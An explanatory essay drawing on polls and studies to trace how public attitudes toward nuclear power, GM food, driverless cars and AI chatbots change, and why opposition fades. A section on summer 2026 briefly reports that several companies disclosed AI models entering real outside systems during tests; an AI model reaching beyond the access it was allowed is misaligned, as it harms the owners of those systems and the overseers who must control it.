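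In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as in 1978 (the correlation was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order). Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were still near the top and food coloring near the bottom. But participants now considered 66% of the risks acceptable and 26% too high. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the risks had actually fallen. For example, US firearm deaths fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011.

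Ratings of some hazards had changed a lot. Nuclear power ranked only tenth of the 30 on unknown risk, though it still had the highest average on the dread scale. People dreaded commercial flying much less as deadly crashes became rarer. Pesticides and spray cans seemed better understood after governments tightened the rules on both. Ratings of surgery and contraceptives had hardly changed. Vaccinations and school football had risen on both dimensions, even though vaccines had become safer and more effective. Decades of familiarity therefore do not guarantee that fear will fade.

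These comparisons are rough. Neither group was a random sample, and the League members may have been stricter judges. Some of the 2013 answers also look odd. On average, participants wanted skiing to be between 7 and 12 times safer but accepted handguns at about their current level of danger. The participants were split into groups of only 33 and 42, so a few extreme answers could have distorted the averages.

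Starr's link between benefit and acceptable risk also held up poorly, with weak correlations in 1978 (0.31 and 0.42) and none in 2013. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025), 382 people rated the risks and benefits of 24 activities. The more beneficial they thought an activity was, the less risky they thought it was. This makes risk tolerance hard to measure, because someone who accepts a technology after hearing about its benefits may now believe it is less dangerous, rather than be tolerating more danger.

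### Nuclear power: support returned, dread remained

In the mid-1970s, most Americans wanted more nuclear plants. Support fell after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, although the accident released little radiation and caused no known deaths. Support fell further after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union.

Gallup's long-running question about nuclear energy dates from 1994, after these accidents, so it doesn't measure how far support had fallen. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that 57% of Americans favored nuclear energy that year. Opinion was evenly divided in 2001, and support peaked at 62% in 2010. In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in Japan, but supporters still outnumbered opponents in the United States through 2015. A majority opposed nuclear energy only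 once, in 2016. Gallup points out that gas was cheap then, which probably made other sources of energy seem less necessary.

Support then recovered to 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. Generational turnover is far too slow to explain a six-point rise in two years, so many people must have changed their minds. Pew Research Center found that Democrats' support for expanding nuclear power had risen by 15 points since 2020, to 52%.

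A greater sense of need seems a better explanation than a loss of fear. Gallup suggests that high inflation since 2021 may have played a part. A survey by Bisconti (2026), a firm that has polled on nuclear power since 1983, found that people who considered energy a more serious problem were more favorable to nuclear power. That is only a correlation, but it fits the 2013 risk study, which found that people had become familiar with nuclear power but still dreaded it.

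People are warier of a plant near their own home. In March 2026 a record 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% opposed building a plant in their area, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Opposition was 67% among women and 38% among men. (Even so, an AI data center would be less welcome. Gallup's *Energy* page reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having one in their area.)

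Gallup (2026) reports that local opposition was 63% in 2001 and 59% in 2007, and the question was not asked again until 2026. Generational turnover could account for much of the six-point drop since 2007. About three in ten of today's adults were under 18 in 2007 or not yet born. In 2026, opposition was 47% among adults under 35 and 59% among those 55 and over. If the new adults replaced people who were 12 points more opposed, total opposition would fall by about 3.6 points (0.3 × 12), more than half of the drop. This estimate assumes that the age gap is a lasting difference between generations. The drop itself is also barely larger than sampling error.

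### How protest became delay, cost and closure

A nuclear plant needs permits for a particular site before it can sell any electricity, whereas a social network can launch overnight and deal with complaints afterward. Opponents of a plant can therefore intervene at hearings, in court and through local government while interest accumulates on the owner's debt. If a company had borrowed $2 billion at 10% a year for a plant that was ready to run, a five-year delay would raise the debt to $3.2 billion (2 × 1.1⁵), even if the company won every dispute. In practice, costs also rose because regulators ordered safety changes after Three Mile Island, including changes to plants already under construction.

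The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, was completed but never operated commercially. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants needed emergency plans for the surrounding area. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in a plan, and the state's governor backed the county. The company building the plant finished it anyway. It cost about $6 billion, compared with a 1960s estimate of about $70 million. In 1989 the company agreed to close it.

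Opposition was only one reason for the American slowdown. Orders for reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive. The number of places where opponents could intervene also mattered. France had large protests too, but its centralized government and state-owned electricity company gave opponents fewer ways to intervene, and it built most of its reactors during those years.

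Germany's Green Party, which grew partly out of protests against nuclear power, joined a national coalition in 1998, and a 2002 law banned new plants and limited the lives of existing ones. Angela Merkel's government extended those lives in late 2010. A few months later, within days of the Fukushima accident, it ordered the oldest reactors to shut down temporarily, and that summer parliament voted to close all reactors by the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, the government kept the last three running until April 15, 2023. By then, most Germans told pollsters that the closure was a mistake.

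Fukushima therefore had a far larger effect on policy in Germany than in the United States. The German law also stayed in force after much of the concern of 2011 had faded, whereas Facebook remained free to change its settings again after its concessions in 2006. This made the law a strong restraint on nuclear power, but it did not necessarily make people safer, because Germany kept burning coal that its reactors could have replaced, and air pollution from coal also kills people.

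### Modified food in Europe

Scientists directly alter the genes of genetically modified (GM) crops, for example so that the plants survive a weedkiller. Shipments of GM soybeans from the United States began reaching Europe in 1996. That year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef, which made official assurances about food hard to believe. Campaigners protested, and by the end of the decade large British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

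From 1998 to 2004 the European Union effectively stopped approving new GM crops. Its later rules require a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM. Since 2015 member countries have been able to ban GM farming without proving a new danger to health or the environment, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. European farmers commercially grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

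European opinion stayed hostile to GM food for a long time. In Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, about a quarter of Europeans supported GM food in 2005, and slightly fewer did in 2010. In another Eurobarometer survey in 2010, 66% said they were worried about GM ingredients. In 2019, when respondents instead picked their main worries about food from a list, 27% chose GM ingredients. Most of this apparent fall may be due to the change in question, because someone can be worried about GM food and still leave it off a list of their main worries.

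Low sales are weak evidence of how many shoppers would refuse GM food, because most never had the chance to buy it. Supermarkets stopped stocking it, and food companies changed their recipes to avoid the label. Europe also imports tens of millions of tons of soy products a year for animal feed. Most of this soy is GM, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it need no GM label. Many Europeans who object to the technology therefore depend on it without noticing. American shoppers were in a similar position, because more than 90% of the country's soybeans and corn are GM and there was no compulsory national label until 2022.

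GM food had no accident comparable to Chernobyl, and scientific reviews have found approved GM foods as safe to eat as conventional ones, but European concern lasted. Shoppers gave up much less by avoiding GM food than Facebook users would have by quitting, because the early GM crops mainly benefited farmers and ordinary food was just as good. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules.

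### Fear of driverless cars rises and falls

AAA, an American motoring organization, has surveyed drivers about fully self-driving cars since 2016. The table combines its results as reported by Automotive Fleet, Fortune (2017), Fortune (2018), Cars.com's *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Motor1's *Majority of Drivers Are Afraid of Autonomous Cars, Study Says* (2024) and InsideEVs.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car |
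|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | about 75% | no data |
| Early 2017 | 78% | no data |
| December 2017 | 63% | no data |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% |
| Early 2019 | 71% | no data |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

The rest said they were unsure. The 2025 survey questioned 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points (Puma, 2025, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). If the other surveys were about as precise, a change of less than about six points between two of them could be due to chance.

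In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The share of people afraid of driverless cars rose by ten percentage points between December 2017 and April 2018, reversing two-thirds of the previous year's fall. It was almost as high the following year but had dropped to 55% by 2022, so the effect of the death had probably worn off within four years.

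The share of people afraid then jumped from 55% to 68%. AAA's director of automotive research said it had not expected "such a dramatic decline in trust", according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA* (2023). That survey came months before the worst known robotaxi injury. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. AAA's next survey found 66% afraid, down slightly from 68%. Perhaps most people who could be frightened by such an accident already were.

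The Cruise injury nevertheless had a larger effect on the industry than on the polls. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The state could act without waiting for public opinion to change, because driverless cars need permits.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked about 2,000 drivers a year more detailed questions. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that trust grew in systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge. Trust in fully self-driving cars and comfort with robotaxis fell, while comfort with driverless trains rose, so drivers did not grow used to automation in general.

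The Foundation also surveyed 316 drivers twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Each time, they chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning, from warnings only to a car that drives itself anywhere. In the second survey, 111 chose a lower level than before, 74 chose a higher one and 131 chose the same one. The Foundation describes a drift toward the middle levels, but some of that would happen even if opinions had not changed, because people who start at the top can only move down and those at the bottom can only move up. If inconsistent answers were the only cause, however, about as many people would move up as down. The surplus of downward moves suggests that some of these drivers had become warier, although they do not necessarily represent the country.

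### San Francisco changed its mind

Opinion moved the other way in San Francisco, where driverless taxis became an ordinary sight. In August 2023 the city's transportation agencies, fire department and planning department opposed a plan to let Cruise and Waymo offer paid rides throughout the city at any hour. They said the cars tied up traffic and got in the way of emergency services (The Jakarta Post, 2023). But the decision belonged to the state, which approved the expansion that month. Local governments in California have no specific authority over driverless cars (Velez, 2023, *Driverless AV Experience in San Francisco*), and San Francisco had nothing like the evacuation plan that Suffolk County withheld.

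GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls that asked the city's voters about allowing driverless cars to carry passengers:

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 44% | 67% |
| Oppose | 51% | 29% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

GrowSF is a political group that endorses candidates and favors the technology industry. But the same polling firm ran both surveys, which had 458 and 802 respondents, and sampling error cannot explain a change of 23 points. GrowSF's *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023) dates the earlier poll to September 16–21, 2023, so it also predates the Cruise injury, and support grew despite that accident.

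GrowSF attributes the change to familiarity and Waymo's record. The most common reason supporters gave, cited by 30%, was that the cars were safer than human drivers. But Cruise's cars were no longer on the streets, so voters in 2025 were judging a different service from the one they had known in 2023. Part of the change may therefore reflect better cars more than habit, much as Americans accepted a modified version of caller ID.

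A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters in 2026 found less enthusiasm. According to Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Someone with mixed feelings may still want the cars to be legal, so this doesn't show that support had fallen. The poll followed some failures, including one in December when hundreds of Waymo cars got stuck at intersections during a power outage.

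Los Angeles also has driverless taxis, but opinion there has not followed San Francisco's so far. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,280 county residents that ended in May. Only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted the taxis were safe.

### Does riding change minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026), a larger survey of 8,567 adults, found that 72% of riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders.

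Riding may have reassured riders, or people who were already comfortable may have been the first to try it. In the second survey, about 7% of adults had ridden, and 72% of those riders were comfortable, so comfortable riders made up about 5% of all adults. Comfortable non-riders made up about another 20%. Roughly one comfortable person in five had therefore ridden, compared with about one in 38 of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people must have been about eight times as likely as others to ride.

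That difference is large but plausible. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those 65 and older, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with only some college education. Selection could therefore explain most or all of the gap. The San Francisco polls are better evidence that opinions can change, because they sampled voters in general, whether or not they had ridden. They don't show whether opinions changed because people took a ride, heard about one from a friend or spent two years watching the cars drive past. To find out, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone before and after.

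Riding also seems to affect some attitudes and not others. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transportation to be more reliable. But three-quarters of Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and three-quarters wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation, with little difference between riders and non-riders on either question. A Texas poll also found support for both self-driving vehicles and stronger safety standards, according to Ardary (2026), in *Poll*. People who come to trust the cars may therefore still support rules for them, which is one reason not to treat growing comfort with an AI system as a demand for less regulation.

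## AI chatbots and agents: use and worry rising together

Only about 7% of American adults have ridden in a driverless car, but about half use AI chatbots, which answer typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, on November 30, 2022. Newer systems called agents carry out tasks themselves, for example by using websites, email and files.

### Worry jumped in 2023, before most people had tried a chatbot

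Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the answers, from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), beside the share of adults who use ChatGPT, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The two sets of figures come from different surveys, sometimes months apart.

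| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | no data |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by two to one in 2021 and by almost six to one in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the start of August 2023. Pew changed its wording between the 2021 and 2022 surveys, when the answers barely moved, so the new wording can't explain this jump.

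Personal experience probably can't explain the 14-point rise in concern either. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so users alone could account for the rise only if nearly eight in ten of them (14 of 18) had become more concerned than excited. Much of the new worry probably came from people who had heard about chatbots but never tried one.

Over the next three years ChatGPT use more than doubled, while concern nationwide stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew changed its ChatGPT question in 2026, when it began asking about other chatbots too, but use had already nearly doubled by 2025 under the old wording. By February 2026, 49% of adults used some chatbot and 24% used one every day.

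### Expected harm has grown since 2025

Other surveys show worry rising along with use, mostly in the past two years. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares telephone polls of random samples of Americans from April 2025 and March 2026.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyze data | 17% | 27% |
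| Have used AI to create images | 16% | 24% |
| Have used AI for school or work projects | 24% | 27% |
| Say they have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expect more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |

The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four and the share with no opinion fell by seven. The rise therefore doesn't mean that 11 in every 100 people switched from a positive view of AI to a negative one. In 2026, 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as the year before.

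Many people who worry about AI also use it. In March 2026, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and only 27% said they had never used it. Even if that entire 27% was concerned, so was another 53% of Americans.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Someone looking at the data in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that AI was becoming normal in the usual way. Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026.

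Pew's figure rose by two points in the same year that Gallup's rose by eight. The difference may come from the questions. Pew asks how people feel, and someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 has no stronger answer to give. The same person can still become more certain that AI will do harm, which is what Gallup and Quinnipiac ask about.

### Young adults turned against it fastest

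Younger people use AI more than older people. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and over. But their worry has also grown especially quickly. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), 55% of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, up 24 points since 2021. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

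The share of Pew's under-30 group who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and most of that rise must come from people changing their minds. Seven of the 12 birth years in the 2026 group were already in it in 2021. If concern among those people had stayed at 31%, then 89% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited for the group to reach 55%.

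Young people were more relaxed about location sharing than older people, so acceptance could be expected to grow as younger generations replaced older ones. Today's young adults are more concerned about AI than older adults, so the same process would raise concern about AI if they keep their views as they age.

Worry about jobs seems to be an important reason for this growing wariness. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links it to the fear that AI will replace workers. The share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. This worry differs from most of the earlier ones. People may get used to being on a map or having a microphone in the kitchen, but finding a chatbot useful does little to reassure someone who fears being replaced by it. Still, people are more pessimistic about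 the job market than about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults expected fewer jobs, while 30% of employed people worried that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in 2025.

Political differences have widened too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Another September article, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. YouGov uses opt-in samples, and the gap is smaller in Pew's randomly recruited sample, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, as Roser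 notes. If concern is becoming partisan, some future changes in it will reflect politics rather than experience with AI.

### The same people, four months apart

These surveys question different people each time, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a panel study from the University of Pennsylvania that questioned the same 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Answers to a general question about AI can therefore stay about the same while opinion on a specific issue changes substantially.

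Reported use fell, unlike in the longer-running surveys. The share who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. These changes are probably too large to be sampling error. The end of the school year may have contributed, because near-daily use among under-30s fell from 25% to 14%. But it also fell among people 65 and over, from 17% to 11%. Some respondents may also have stopped thinking of the AI built into search engines and phones as AI.

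Annenberg also broke down its answers by how much people used AI. The table shows the share of each group that expected a negative impact. Light users had used AI one to a few times in the past month.

| Negative impact expected on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
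| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

On the general question, heavy users were far less negative than non-users. YouGov (2026) found a similar gap in March, when 47% of all Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had only seen other people use it. As with people who had ridden in driverless cars, it is unclear from such a gap whether use reassured people or worried people stayed away. Annenberg's interviews followed some people as they started or stopped using AI, which could help answer this, but its report does not relate changes in use to changes in attitude.

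The last two rows are easier to interpret. Heavy users expected as much harm to privacy and jobs as people who had never used AI. Using AI may reassure people about other subjects, but it has not reassured them about these two. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, people were most negative about privacy, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%).

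### Where AI is more welcome

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In South Korea, for example, 16% were more concerned than excited in 2025, compared with 50% of Americans.

In polls by the company Ipsos across about 30 countries, an average of 39% of people said in 2022 that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 52% said so in 2023. This 13-point rise closely matches the one in Pew's American series over roughly the same months, so the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release extended beyond the United States. But the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in these products also rose between 2022 and 2024, by ten points in both Germany and France, eight in Britain and four in the United States, according to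 Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. In 2024 it was 83% in China, 80% in Indonesia and 39% in the United States.

Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the population, which probably inflates enthusiasm there. Trends within each country are more reliable than differences between countries. These trends show that nervousness and belief in the benefits can grow together, which a question that makes people choose between concern and excitement would miss.

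More recent evidence from Britain is less favorable. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, that worry was growing. The poll came so soon after the warnings that only a later one could show whether the increase lasted.

### Chatbots that remember, imitate and act

"AI" covers many products, and some of their features have caused separate alarm. A chatbot with memory keeps facts from earlier conversations and adds them to new requests, so someone who once mentioned an illness may hear about it again weeks later. Software can copy a person's voice from a short recording. An agent may use its owner's logins to read messages, change files or buy things.

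At least one such feature has already drawn protest and returned after concessions. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which takes frequent pictures of a computer's screen so that the owner can search for anything they have seen on it. Security researchers objected that an intruder could read the whole record. Microsoft delayed the feature, made it opt-in and released it in April 2025. This took less than a year, whereas Germany went 13 years without new Street View pictures. Recall's return shows that Microsoft thought it could sell a safer version, but it is weak evidence of how many people were comfortable with it.

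The most useful number for any of these features would be the objection rate, meaning the share of users who refuse it. AI companies can count how many users switch off a chatbot's memory or decline to connect their email, just as Amazon could count the Echo owners who chose not to send it their voice recordings. But the rate would measure objection well only if users knew about the setting, and many Echo owners did not.

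The closest trend data concern the tasks people give to AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. It did not change for hiring recommendations. Most of the shift was toward the view that AI is about as good as a person, not better. These answers measure how capable people think AI is, not whether they accept it. Someone can rate a chatbot's medical advice highly and still object to the company keeping a record of their symptoms.

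People's ChatGPT requests are better evidence of what they are willing to share. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. Practical advice has become the most common use, at 28.1% of requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer accounts (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

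People seem to be using chatbots in more parts of their private lives, but the figures are shares of a growing total. If total requests grew by more than 60%, the number of work requests rose even though their share fell (51.6 ÷ 32.2 = 1.6). Newcomers may also use ChatGPT differently from early users, and some work has probably moved to business accounts that employers pay for. So the figures don't show that individual people have become more open with chatbots.

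Few Americans want AI to make important decisions without human supervision. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 27% of Americans used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% did not want AI involved at all. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted a human as well.

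Both are single surveys, so they can't show whether people are becoming more willing to hand over control. They also concern decisions by hospitals, banks and employers, and someone who wants a human to decide on their parole may still be happy for an agent to book their train tickets.

Two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed the public in late 2022 and again in late 2024 about particular uses of AI, such as police face recognition, cancer detection and decisions on welfare payments. AI grew rapidly between the two surveys, and people became more concerned about these uses while seeing about as much benefit in them as before.

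### After the incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had entered real outside systems during tests. Polling from that period gives a rough indication of how the public responds to an actual failure. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported a September poll of 1,277 adults in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March.

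A three-point rise is within the margin of error for a difference between two such polls, which is about four points. August is also a poor baseline, because the disclosures had already begun. Even a clear rise could have had another cause, because a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction. Late that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected more harm than good from AI, about the same as in March.

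The incidents therefore had at most a small effect on the general mood. By comparison, fear of driverless cars rose ten points between the AAA surveys before and after Elaine Herzberg's death. Inattention doesn't seem to be the reason, since 69% of people in the Reuters poll said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development. Perhaps most people who could be alarmed already were, as 80% had told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned. Or the incidents may have changed what people thought about agents in particular. A question about AI's impact on society might not show that change, just as Annenberg's general question did not show the swing against data centers.

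It is harder to say whether use changed. The ChatGPT figures that Rijo reported in October are shares of requests, which would stay the same if every kind of request fell by the same proportion. The Rutgers figure for daily use has no matching figure from before the incidents. Most users also had little reason to stop, because the failures happened in companies' own tests, not in the chatbots people had at home. Pew finished its latest survey on June 28, before the disclosures, so repeating it would give a cleaner comparison of concern before and after them than any of these polls.

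### Has AI broken the pattern?

Use of AI has grown enormously without worry fading, and some earlier technologies followed a similar course. Smart speaker ownership doubled between 2017 and 2022, while owners became more likely to say that the listening bothered them. Facebook users also became more guarded as the site grew. The protest over Facebook's News Feed faded quickly, but it concerned a single feature that people could judge for themselves within weeks.

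AI has also changed too much for anyone to get used to all of it. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, it gave speech and picture recognition as examples. Five years later, the same question also covered chatbots, agents and perhaps a data center planned nearby. People may have grown comfortable with the older uses while starting to worry about the newer ones, which could keep the overall figure steady at 52%.

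Some evidence supports this second reading, that general worry hides growing acceptance of each separate use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Fewer people expected harm to themselves (31%) than to society (40%). But acceptance has not grown for every use. Americans have become more pessimistic about AI in education, the British have become more concerned about several specific uses, and heavy users are as worried about privacy as people who don't use AI.

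People seem to have accepted asking a chatbot for help when they choose to. They can ignore a bad answer or stop using the chatbot. They have much less say over whether an employer cuts jobs, a court uses AI in a parole decision, or a company's agent gets into somebody else's computers. So far there is little sign that using a chatbot makes people more comfortable with any of these.

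## Why people come to accept what they opposed

Americans have used AI chatbots more since 2023 without becoming less worried about AI, so using a technology does not always reassure people. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied several other ways opposition might fade. The reason it fades matters, because people who have merely given up, or who accepted a change only during an emergency, may object again.

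### Making peace with a settled rule

Psychologists call it *rationalization* when people reinterpret an unwelcome situation so that it seems better. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) tested whether people do this more once a change has happened. She surveyed people within days of three changes taking effect, some before and some after. People can learn little about how a change works in practice in a few days, so a sudden improvement in attitudes probably has another cause.

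In 2014 San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that the 50 residents surveyed in the week after the ban viewed it more favorably than the 29 surveyed just before it. The two groups were made up of different people, recruited through Facebook, and were small enough that they could easily have differed from the start.

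The next study followed smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking on restaurant patios and in some other public places in 2015. The smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did in places the law would cover. Two days before the law took effect, 127 of them answered again and gave much the same estimates. Another 121 answered again two days after it took effect, and said they had smoked less in those places than they had originally reported. Laurin concludes that the second group had adjusted their memories so that the law seemed to restrict them less. But some may have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal.

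The third study is the strongest because it surveyed the same 621 Americans three times: in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Nearly twice as many became more positive about him after the inauguration as became more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that even people who had wanted another candidate or disliked his performance that day tended to become more positive. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a change overestimate the opposition it will meet. That may be true of the first week, but Trump's national approval rating fell during 2017, so an early improvement is a poor guide to opinion a year later.

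People seem to rationalize a change only when they think it is certain. For *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and they favored the change more than the first group did. A third group read that the change was likely but depended on a majority vote by officials. They favored it less than the first group did, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

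Perhaps the students took a firm government decision as a sign that the policy was good. To test this, Laurin and colleagues had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the American ban was certain, people cared less about being able to use a phone while driving, and when it was only likely, they cared more. Bans in India had neither effect, though they were the same sign that a government thought the policy wise. With about 32 people in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The pattern fits Street View in Germany, which caused far less argument once Google and the regulator had settled the rules in advance.

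A much larger study, *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025), looked at *reactance*, the anger and resistance people feel when someone restricts their freedom. It used a survey of 49,674 people in 26 European countries, carried out in 2005 and 2006. Between the two rounds, Belgium, Scotland and Spain introduced bans on smoking in indoor workplaces. Average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium but did not fall significantly in Spain, according to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*. The researchers suspect that Spaniards kept arguing because their ban was only partial. Their explanation fits Laurin and colleagues' view that a restriction with exceptions is less than certain, but three countries are too few to test it.

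Smokers may also have learned that the bans were bearable. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004. Support among Irish smokers for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% before the law to 46% eight or nine months after it. By then they had spent many evenings in smoke-free pubs, and some may have found they enjoyed them.

Granulo and colleagues' experiments did not involve this kind of learning. The researchers asked 4,629 people in Britain and Germany to read about a policy, such as a vaccine mandate, a motorway speed limit or a ban on driving to work. Half read that the government planned to introduce it in a year, and half that it had been in force for a year. On average, resistance was 16% lower among people who thought the policy was already in force. Those reading about a planned policy thought more about what they would lose, while those reading about an existing one thought more about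 what society gained, which probably explains the difference. Asking people to write about their own losses increased resistance, and describing the benefits to society reduced it.

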